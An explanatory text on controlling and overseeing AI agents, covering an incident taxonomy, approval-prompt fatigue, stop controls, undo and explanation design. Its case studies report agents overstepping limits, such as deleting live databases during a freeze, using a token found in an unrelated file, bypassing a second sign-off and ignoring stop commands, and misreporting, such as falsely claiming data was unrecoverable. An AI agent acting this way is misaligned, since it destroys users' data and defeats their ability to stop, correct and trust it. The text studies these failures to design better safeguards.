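Suppose the mail assistant has started quoting last year's prices. Its owner wants it to stop quoting prices, keep answering everything else, and take back the letters it sent this morning. With only an on/off switch, the owner has to either accept more wrong prices or answer 100 messages a day by hand.

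### A taxonomy of 695 incidents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures of this kind in two public collections of AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records and checked 950 candidates against the original news reports. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people, and sorted them into 12 failure modes. An incident could belong to more than one.

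Autonomy counted as low if a person was involved in each contribution the agent made (453 incidents), and as high if the agent led the work while the person only delegated, approved or watched (242 incidents). All 12 modes occurred at both levels, but in different forms. The table shows the five modes most relevant to limiting, stopping and undoing what a system does.

| Failure mode | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy | Incidents (low / high) |
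|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | A smart speaker played loud music at 2 am, and its absent owner could not stop it by phone | A coding agent deleted a database during a freeze | 45 / 36 |
| No time to intervene | A phone alert named the winner of a darts final before the match | A coding agent deleted a database in about nine seconds | 6 / 54 |
| Failed intervention or handover | A companion chatbot continued sexual advances after users rejected them | An agent went on deleting mail after stop commands | 25 / 17 |
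| No effective repair | A false accusation against a journalist returned three days after its removal | An agent clearing one project's cache deleted a whole drive partition | 22 / 20 |
| Overextended authority | An assistant returned code that its owners had since made private | An agent used an engineer's access to avoid a second sign-off | 16 / 28 |

The other seven modes are people not knowing they are dealing with an AI, information of unknown origin, hidden actions, actions beyond the request, undetected errors, gradual drift in behaviour, and unhealthy dependence on the agent.

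The counts include only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail. Journalists favour severe cases, and companies rarely publicise failures they catch themselves. Wang and colleagues also checked 280 of the records the search had passed over and found that 23 met their criteria, which implies that the search missed about 230 incidents in all.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes how agents fail but not whether they fail. Their data support the first claim but can't support the second, because the data include only failures and would look much the same if agents with low autonomy failed a tenth as often. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

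The incidents are better evidence that intermediate controls are missing. When a design tool from the software company Figma kept reproducing Apple's weather app, Figma disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower limit to apply. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If he had been able to restrict it to reporting prices, he would have received a list.

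### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025).

According to SaaStr's account, the freeze failed because it existed only as instructions to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters, and the platform had no way to enforce it. Development and live use also shared one database, which the SaaStr team had not realised, so the agent's ordinary working access extended to the live data. Instructions make a language model less likely to do something, but they don't remove its ability to do it.

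The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that he could not restore the data. He recovered it, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. After a failure, users should check the backups themselves, because an agent's description of the damage may be as unreliable as its actions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced separate databases for development and live use, and a planning mode in which the agent changes nothing. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases is a stronger remedy because, according to Replit, the agent now cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it.

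The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When a user publishes an app, changes that the agent made to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. But this protection again depends on someone reading a prompt, because if the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the live database loses the column's contents.

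### Stop commands that did not work

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected her inbox to OpenClaw, the agent that sent the students' unreviewed emails. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she says this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compact its history, condensing earlier messages to fit the model's limited memory, and it lost her instruction in the process.

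The agent started clearing out the inbox. Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, then sent messages at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop. It continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it and ended the process. She explained why the deletions began but not why the stop messages failed. They probably failed because they arrived as ordinary chat, which the agent had to read and act on while it was busy with the task. A control that ends the process directly works even if the agent doesn't act on a message.

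It is unclear how much mail she lost. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. The commands in Yue's screenshot refer to moving messages to the trash, where people can usually recover them. There is better evidence that the stop commands failed, because the screenshot shows it.

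Successfully stopping a system may come too late for actions already under way. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecoms company whose software kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the software did not bring back the technicians already on the road.

Buyers cannot easily find out in advance how well an agent's stop control works. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 kinds of information, including emergency stops, on each of 30 prominent agents. They used public documents and developers' corrections and did not test how the agents behaved, so an entry can show that a developer describes a stop control, but not that the control works from a phone in the middle of a task. They also found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries.

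### Nine seconds to intervene

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the company's test system when it ran into a problem with login details. The company's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent searched for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

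Even someone watching the screen would probably have been too late. The volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 seconds to review an ordinary approval prompt. For actions this fast, a control has to work before the action starts or make the result reversible.

Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours after the deletion, while the data was still missing. He had restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and he was helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

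Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the company later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports. The backups that PocketOS could see appeared to be gone, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, so the agent had not destroyed every copy.

People who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its command through the programming interface that scripts use, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

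Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, writes that every Railway token carried full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the job required.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. He calls this a confession, but the list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation on request. Crane also reports that the rules match those in Cursor's published instructions and in his own project's instructions. If so, this is another case in which written limits failed.

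### An engineer's permissions

In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated part of a system at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that this interrupted a service for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would.

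Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the incident affected only a cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers enquired about it. It denies the newspaper's report of a second incident affecting AWS. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the problem was access control, not autonomy.

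Amazon's distinction has some merit, because an agent's access and how often it must consult a person are separate settings. But if the employees are right, the agent's borrowed access affected both, because it let the agent make a change that a second person should have seen first.

A two-person rule protects against one person's mistake only if two people look at the change. If an agent acts under an engineer's identity, the system may count the engineer as one of the two even if the engineer has not looked at the change. An agent should therefore have its own identity, which never counts towards the sign-off. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

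### Why people stop reading approval prompts

A default that asks for authorisation, like Kiro's, protects people only if they read the requests. The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company's figure in August 2026 was 97%. The two figures may cover different users, so they don't prove that people have become less careful.

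Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, and 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules cover everything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. In the company's earlier study, even experienced users seldom interrupted the agent.

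People learn from harmless prompts that the next one will probably be harmless too, and they are usually right. Reading it interrupts their work now, while the benefit comes rarely. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose one command in 1,000 would waste a working day of 480 minutes. The average time that each prompt saves is then:

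early in a session: 0.001 × 0.17 × 480 = 0.08 minutes, or about 5 seconds

after 50 prompts: 0.001 × 0.05 × 480 = 0.024 minutes, or about 1.4 seconds

Reading and judging a command takes longer than 1.4 seconds, so by then the prompts waste more time than they save. As people pay less attention, the prompts protect them less, which gives them even less reason to read. The catch rates are the only real figures in this example. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the rates compare different people, and some of the drop may reflect differences between testers.

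Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has software check risky actions and sends only some of them to the user. The software blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, while testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six commands that the software missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results come from a company promoting its own feature, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas real ones are harder to judge. In the earlier tests, the software missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

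Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose the mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is easier if they haven't had to answer hundreds of trivial prompts.

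### Five controls and their costs

The incidents suggest five controls. The checklist starts with those that prevent harm even when no one is watching and ends with those needed after something has gone wrong.

1. Enforce limits outside the prompt. The database, the account or the network should refuse a forbidden command whatever the agent's instructions are. The cost is setup work and lost flexibility. Anthropic notes that a sandbox, an isolated area for the agent to work in, needs new configuration for each new capability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. Replit's users may also find that their app goes offline briefly when they publish changes to its database.

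2. Narrow permissions and let them expire. If a job needs a token for an hour but the token is valid for a year, any software that finds it can use it for the other 8,759 hours. Railway's newer connection for AI tools issues short-lived tokens and lets users choose which projects each tool may reach. The cost is administration and stalled work, since an agent whose permission runs out at 2 am may sit idle until morning. If renewals come too often, people will approve them unread.

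3. Pause before irreversible steps. The service that carries out the action should impose the pause, because an agent may bypass a prompt in its own interface by contacting the service directly. Crane wants a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. The cost is delay, and some unattended scripts would stop working because they rely on commands taking effect at once. The delay is easier to accept because irreversible actions are rare.

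4. Make the stop control work from any device. It should end the process or withdraw the agent's access, without relying on the agent to read a message. The cost is a separate channel that someone has to build and secure, since a thief with the owner's phone could halt the work. Stopping can also leave a mess. If an agent has moved half of 1,000 files, the designer needs to have decided whether it should finish, reverse the move or leave the files where they are.

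5. Preserve what undoing needs. Deleted data should remain recoverable for a time, with backups in a place that the agent's permissions don't reach. The cost is extra storage, and data that someone wanted gone stays around longer. The length of the delay matters too. If an agent deletes a database at 4 pm on Friday, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday afternoon, before most staff are back at work. Replit allows seven days to recover a database that someone has removed.

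Undo does not work for every action. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another person from a waiting list while exploring a booking system, and could not restore that person's place when its user asked. Only the first four controls help with actions like this, which affect someone outside the system.

When undo works reliably, it can justify more autonomy because errors do less damage. It can cut the time lost to an error from 60 minutes to 2, so the assistant doesn't need to be as accurate before it acts without asking.

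For the mail assistant, an outgoing queue would provide much of this. The mail server, not the assistant, would hold each letter for 15 minutes, and the owner could freeze the queue from a phone. When the owner discovered the old prices, they could set the server to hold every letter that contains a currency sign and send the rest. Customers would wait 15 minutes longer for answers, and the owner would still have to correct the letters already sent.

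## What to explain at each level

The owner won't know to freeze the outgoing queue until they find out that the mail assistant is quoting last year's prices. People therefore need transparency as well as a stop control. Transparency is the extent to which a system shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. How much transparency they need, and when, depends on how they share the work with the system.

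### How the need changes with control

In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) argue that an explanation can be unhelpful, beneficial or critical, depending on how closely person and system cooperate. An explanation is unhelpful to someone steering a robot by remote control, who already knows why it turned left. When a system supports a person's decision, as in medical diagnosis or search and rescue, an explanation can be critical because the person must decide whether to accept the advice. They argue that the need disappears again when the system has full control, particularly if the reason for its decision is obvious.

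Most of this applies to the mail assistant. An owner who writes every letter by hand doesn't need the assistant to explain anything. An owner who has to approve a refund needs to know why the assistant chose to offer one. If the assistant files newsletters by itself, few owners want a reason for each one.

The claim about full autonomy is weaker when the assistant sends letters. Suppose it offers a customer $40 when the current price is $55, and a week later the customer insists on paying $40. The owner wants to know where the figure came from, and the software's maker wants to know whether the same fault affects other customers. Nobody needed an explanation when the letter went out, and the reason for the price would have seemed obvious. But if the assistant didn't record which price list it used, nobody can find out where the $40 came from.

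Rosenfeld and Richardson list debugging, safety and legal checks among the reasons for explaining a system, and note that some explanations are for outsiders such as regulators. They treat many of these explanations as beneficial rather than critical, because the system can work just as well without them. That is true of a single decision, but a fault that nobody can trace will probably recur. They also mention text classifiers that were accurate but relied on a text's heading instead of its content. An assistant that recognised complaints by their subject lines might do well for months, then fail when the company changed its contact form.

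Under full autonomy, the user may need less explanation while the system works, but anyone who has to correct or contest a decision afterwards needs more.

The explanation also has to be faithful, which Rosenfeld and Richardson define as matching the logic that the system used. A justification only argues that the decision was right, and may have no connection to how the system reached it. The "confession" by the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data may also have had no connection to the real cause. A log that the mail server writes automatically is better evidence than reasons the assistant composes when someone asks.

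People who believe they have full manual control need to know about any automatic function that can still act. The Lion Air pilots were flying by hand, but their manuals did not mention the software that was moving the stabiliser.

### What to show in each role

The table applies this to the five user roles. It also lists what people need to know after the work is done and whenever the level of autonomy changes.

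| Who needs it | What they need to know | What the mail assistant could show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the tool covers, and which automatic functions are still on | "Search covers mail since 2024. Automatic filing is on." |
| Collaborator | Who is doing which part, and what has changed | "Order details added. Delivery date left for you." |
| Consultant | The plan, its assumptions and the alternatives | "Plan: offer a refund. A replacement is also in stock." |
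| Approver | The reasons, the uncertainty and the effect of approving | "Price from the March list. No April list found. Approving sends the letter at once." |
| Observer | The current action, the next action and the limits | "Answering delivery questions. Next: 12 price requests. Legal claims wait for you." |
| Anyone who checks or contests the work later | What happened, when, and on what information | The letter, its recipient, the time, the price list and who approved it |
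| Anyone affected by a change of level | Who is in control now, and why that changed | "Automatic sending stopped at 2:10 pm because the price list expired. You now send all replies." |

The message to the approver describes the uncertainty in words, such as "no April list found", rather than as a score, such as "87% confident". The words give the approver something to look up, and agents often overestimate their own accuracy. The message also explains what approving will do, which many approval prompts leave unclear.

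When the level changes, the assistant needs to tell the owner who now handles the replies and why the level changed. If it showed only that automatic sending had stopped, the owner might assume that a colleague had taken over the replies, or might switch automatic sending back on with the old price list still in place.

The table is a design argument that experiments support only in part, partly because research has concentrated on systems with high autonomy. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) reviewed 135 papers on explanations in automated driving. Most concerned levels 4 and 5, at which the car rarely or never needs a driver. Levels 1 to 3, at which driver and car share the work or hand it over, received little attention. If Rosenfeld and Richardson are right, these are the levels where explanations matter most. Only 67 of the papers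 specified who the explanations were for.

### Showing the evidence behind the advice

Highly automated aids tend to leave people poorly prepared to respond when the automation fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, suggests that transparency could reduce this problem while keeping the benefits of automation. He calls this a possible "free lunch" because the usual remedy, a lower level of autonomy, also makes the aid less useful.

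His evidence comes from simulated air traffic control. Forty-eight people with experience of the job used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, for example by telling one to climb. The ordinary radar screen shows aircraft from above, so it gives no picture of their heights. Half the participants also had a side view that pictured their heights. After a period in which the aid was always right, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent one aircraft into the path of another.

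Without the side view, participants handled this first failure much worse than routine traffic. With it, their performance dropped much less, they did slightly better in routine work, and their situation awareness was higher whether or not the aid was reliable.

The talk combines results from two experiments, neither of which compared the aid with a less automated one, so it is unknown whether the side view would help as much as a lower level of autonomy. The side view let participants see the other aircraft for themselves rather than explaining the aid's reasoning. For the mail assistant, the equivalent is to show the current price list next to the draft, so the owner can compare the two figures without having to judge an argument.

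What people learn before they start can also matter. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the instructions described which features of a collision problem an aid used to make its recommendations. People who had this information followed the aid more and performed better. In another experiment, the aid displayed a confidence estimate with each recommendation, which brought no benefit. Perhaps a number alone gave people nothing to check, but the experiments weren't designed to test that explanation.

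In both experiments, how much people trusted the aid was only weakly linked to how often they followed it. Asking users whether an explanation increased their trust is therefore a poor way to find out whether it changed what they do.

Increasing trust isn't always the aim of an explanation. *Why Not Explain?* describes a study in which 101 people assessed an automated car's behaviour. Explanations that gave causes improved their understanding and task performance, but did not directly increase their trust. This would disappoint a company trying to win customers, but for safety it may be better if people understand a system's weaknesses and trust it no more than before.

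An explanation can usefully lower trust. In their review, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describe a study by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who could see the car's level of uncertainty trusted it less than drivers who could not. The reviewers take this as a sign that these drivers' trust better matched the car's performance. That is plausible, but lower average trust doesn't prove it. Trust would have to fall when the car was likely to fail, but not at other times.

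### When reasons lead to overreliance

Explaining why a system makes mistakes can reduce disuse but also cause misuse. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students judged the Fort Sill photographs with a decision aid. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might go wrong. Those who knew why trusted and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

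One possible reason is that an explanation makes an error seem like a special case. An owner who learns that the mail assistant sometimes misreads scanned invoices may feel safe with every other invoice, although the explanation doesn't show that the assistant reads those correctly. The warning helps only if the owner can recognise scanned invoices and knows how often the assistant gets other invoices wrong.

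Whether more reliance on a system is good depends on how harmful it is to accept its wrong work and to reject its right work. In a hypothetical example, an assistant drafts 100 letters and gets 90 right. Giving reasons for each draft makes the owner more willing to accept both the 90 right drafts and the 10 wrong ones.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the owner accepts a right draft | 80% | 95% |
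| Chance that the owner accepts a wrong draft | 40% | 60% |
| Right drafts rewritten needlessly, out of 90 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Wrong drafts sent, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |

The reasons prevent 13.5 needless rewrites but lead the owner to accept two more wrong letters. If a rewrite takes 5 minutes and a wrong letter wastes 60, the owner saves 67.5 minutes and loses 120. For filing suggestions with the same acceptance rates, the reasons can save time overall. If moving a message by hand takes half a minute and a misfiled one wastes 2 minutes, the owner saves 6.75 minutes and loses 4.

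The assistant can still give its reasons for letters. The reasons in this example, such as "This price matches our usual offer", do harm because they sound equally convincing whether the draft is right or wrong. The date of the price list is more useful, because an old date gives the owner grounds to reject the draft.

### Wrong explanations in a car that drives well

An explanation can also affect whether people want to take control. Goldman and Bustin's *Trusting Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports two large online studies with simulated drives. Explanations of the risk in a situation and the car's planned action could reduce participants' discomfort and improve their understanding of the manoeuvre. According to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, such explanations also made participants less willing to take manual control, and so could prevent disuse.

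This evidence only partly supports the claim that explanations prevent unnecessary takeovers. The participants watched simulations online, and they may be more or less willing to take control at the wheel. Being less willing is also an improvement only if the car can handle the situation. In a partly automated car, a confident explanation might keep a driver from correcting a real error, the same overreliance that Dzindolet and colleagues found.

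Explanations can be wrong even when the driving is right. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens then. Their 232 participants each watched nine simulated scenes, such as a car braking for a pedestrian. They saw every scene three times, in a random order. The car drove identically each time, and only its spoken and written explanation changed:

- The accurate version explained that the car was braking because a pedestrian was crossing.
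- The version with a wrong reason described the braking correctly but blamed a cyclist.
- The version with a wrong action and reason described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

The table shows average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, except in the control row, which shows how often people chose to rely on the car instead of driving themselves. All differences between versions were statistically significant.

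| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Preferred to leave control to the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The participants may have been reasoning sensibly when they lost confidence in the driving, though the drop surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving never changed. If a car displays "cyclist" when a pedestrian is crossing, perhaps its cameras misidentified the person and it braked correctly by luck. Only the researchers knew that the driving was always correct. Some of the wrong descriptions would have led to a crash if the car had acted on them. Those lowered confidence by a further 0.45 points, as one would expect if participants took the explanations as evidence of what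 the car had perceived.

Even with accurate explanations, participants chose manual driving nearly two thirds of the time. The drop may also not be as large on a real road. The participants were about 24 on average and were watching clips of 10 to 30 seconds. They also saw the same scene with different explanations, which made mistakes easier to notice. A passenger reading a book might never find out that the car had confused a pedestrian with a cyclist.

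People also need to know a subject to notice a wrong explanation. Most adults can recognise a cyclist, but Kaufman and colleagues note that in unfamiliar fields, Cabitza and colleagues found that non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system. The owner of the mail assistant would probably notice if it named the wrong customer when explaining a refund, but might accept a false statement about tax law. So the same fault in an explanation could cause disuse in one task and misuse in another.

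A system's explanations can also fail, so designers need to measure their accuracy separately from that of its actions. If an assistant can reliably report which price list it used but not why it chose a friendly tone, it should name the price list and leave out the reason for the tone.

### Too much information, or too late

Users often ask for more information than they can use. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* describes a driving-simulator study with 39 people. Drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their responses to road hazards. A satisfaction survey would have favoured the design with more information despite this possible delay.

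Running commentary has a similar problem. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that explaining ordinary manoeuvres, such as stopping at a red light, can help new users trust a car, but soon overwhelms them and raises their workload. Norman's first officer, who wonders aloud why he keeps steering to the left, is useful because he speaks up when something is odd. If he also described every routine correction, the captain would probably stop listening.

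Less explanation can even make a system seem better. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people set up a small simulated computer network with an AI agent. The person connected the cables and the agent configured the devices. Some people worked with a low-autonomy agent and others with a high-autonomy one. Everyone did the task twice, once with an agent that explained little and once with one that explained a lot. They judged the agent that explained less to be more trustworthy and more competent.

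These were opinions about the agent, so they don't show that people worked better with less explanation or knew when to doubt the agent. The person and the agent also had separate jobs, and someone moving cables may have little use for details of the software settings. People who had to approve those settings might have wanted the same details.

How much explanation helps also depends on people's experience. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study by Paleja and colleagues in which people worked with an AI agent in Minecraft. Explanations improved novices' situation awareness and performance, but did not improve more experienced players' performance. Showing the agent's full decision tree overloaded the novices. A short explanation that people can expand would suit both groups better than one of fixed length.

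Explanations tend to build more trust if they come before the car acts, according to Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, but there may not be time for one. They quote a takeover message of 21 words, which warns that automated driving is about to end because of busy intersections and asks the driver to switch to manual and take care. Read aloud at 150 words a minute, it takes:

21 / 150 × 60 = 8.4 seconds

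If the warning started 7 seconds before the car reached its limit, the message would not finish in time, and the instruction to take over comes in its second half. "Take over: busy junction" takes 1.6 seconds to say. The driver can hear the rest later, or learn before the first trip that the system can't handle busy junctions. Explaining this in advance takes up no time in an emergency, and *Transparent systems, opaque results* provides some evidence that advance explanations work.

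The mail assistant's owner has more time to read explanations than a driver does, but would soon ignore them if every message came with one. The assistant could volunteer an explanation only when a draft departs from what it usually does, and explain other drafts on request.

### Reading an agent's activity trace

Many AI agents show a trace, a running list of the steps they have taken and the reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether people can use a trace to find mistakes. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code.

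In the study with the high failure counts described earlier, participants had the agent's usual trace of text, summaries and screenshots, but found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Another participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

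The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text summary cited screenshots for its statements. A checklist showed which requirements the result met and which assumptions the agent had made. The table covers only the tasks that the agent answered incorrectly.

| Summary | Share of wrong answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
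| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart may contribute to this, because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the page.

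For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to the evidence. Each participant judged four results with it and four with the usual trace. Half the results were wrong.

| | Usual trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
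| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct results. The new interface therefore made people more confident when they missed an error, without helping them catch more errors.

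With so few participants, the effect sizes are uncertain. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also do the tasks themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. In daily use, few people would spend four minutes checking each answer.

The green ticks in the checklist may explain the added confidence. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still received a tick.

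This may also explain why richer information helped people reject bad requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. It let them compare each request with facts that did not depend on the agent's judgement, such as the user's original restriction. The side view in air traffic control worked similarly, although the tasks were too different for a firm conclusion.

The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. Participants liked it, and some used it to find errors. An entry such as "youth price estimated, not found" would have warned the people who missed the aquarium mistake. The mail assistant could likewise list what it looked for but did not find. But separate software should compare each price with the current price list and show a tick only if they match.

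### When to change something else

An explanation can help only if the person has time to read it and can act on it. Explanations can't remove some causes of frustration. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) notes that drivers sometimes take over because they dislike how the car drives, correct it briefly, then hand control back. A driver who wants to leave more room beside a cyclist needs a way to adjust the distance, even if the car explains its choice well.

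The same paper points out that simpler driver assistance often doesn't detect when it has left the conditions it was built for. The car then can't warn the driver. Better wording won't help, so the designer has to improve the detection, restrict where the system works, or leave the driver enough of the task to stay alert.

Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish soft protection, which warns people and explains the hazard, from hard protection, which stops them from doing something dangerous. Soft protection fails if someone with poor situation awareness ignores the warning. Hard protection doesn't depend on the person heeding a warning, but it can surprise people who don't know the system. The same distinction applies to limits on the system itself. A mail server that holds back every letter with an outdated price protects the customer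 even if the owner never reads a message about it. The owner still needs to know that the limit exists, or they may think the assistant is broken and switch it off.

The table applies this to the ways in which a wrong level of autonomy can harm the owner or the business.

| Problem | What an explanation can do | When something else has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves a wrong price | Show the current price list beside the draft | If the owner has no time to compare them, software should check the price or the owner should write the letter |
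| The assistant keeps refiling an invoice | Show which rule moved it | The assistant must stop after the owner's correction |
| The owner abandons the assistant after one bad letter | Show which kinds of letter it gets wrong, and how often | If it gets many kinds wrong, it should only file messages |
| Nobody notices that automatic sending has stopped | Announce who now sends replies, and why | If the owner is away, someone else must take over or the replies must wait |
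| The assistant deletes an archive within seconds | Record what it deleted | The deletion needs a delay, a working stop control and a backup |
| The owner can no longer handle a difficult complaint | Provide the history of the dispute | The owner needs regular practice at writing replies |

Explanation helps most with the abandoned assistant and the unnoticed change of level, because both can result from something the owner doesn't know. It helps less with the wrong price, because people can overlook evidence on the screen. The refiled invoice, the deleted archive and the lost skill all require changing what the assistant may do or how much work the owner keeps.

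## Testing whether the level is right

An owner who lets the mail assistant send replies it used to only draft still has to find out whether the change helped. One good week is weak evidence, because the harm from a wrong level of autonomy often appears only when the system fails, when someone has to take over, or after months of use. A test therefore has to include failures, takeovers and long-term use.

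### A test in five steps

Suppose a company wants to choose between two levels of autonomy for an assistant that answers price questions. The assistant could either draft each reply and wait for approval, or send the reply after ten minutes unless someone stops it. The company can test both levels on copies of old messages, so no customer receives a wrong reply.

1. Measure how well people do the task by hand. This step catches a system that is no better than the person, and it provides the standard for judging recovery later. People need practice first, as in the rescue-robot experiments.

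2. Run the same task at two or more levels. This separates the drawbacks of one level from those of automation in general. Everyone should try both levels, half of them in each order, so that practice doesn't favour either. If people also have a second task, they need to know which has priority. Chiou and colleagues found that people who were told to do their best at both sometimes ignored the second task or guessed the answers.

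3. Run routine trials, then stage a failure that nobody expects. The routine trials catch slow or irritating everyday work, and the failure catches inattention. It should come late. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), more people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten, in two of the three versions of the task.

4. Make people take the task back and finish it. Someone may notice a wrong price at once but have no idea which customers have already received it. A test that stops when the person presses "stop" misses this.

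5. Follow real use for months. Only this step catches disuse, loss of skill and a gradual slide into unread approvals. Many of the young people who gave up the older insulin pump's automatic mode did so only after three months. Repeating the manual trial after six months would show whether people have lost skill.

### Why the first failure counts most

A system's failure can surprise people only once, because after that they know it can fail and watch it more closely. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 1.00 second faster the second time than the first, a large difference given that the average takeover time across all the studies was 2.72 seconds.

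Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, tested people using automation that gave them very few failures to learn from. Seventy-three people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation missed one target and raised one false alarm. Only 34% of people caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm, which, unlike the miss, put something on the screen for them to question.

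Trust fell among people who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not. A company that relied on a trust questionnaire would therefore get its best ratings from the people who missed the failures.

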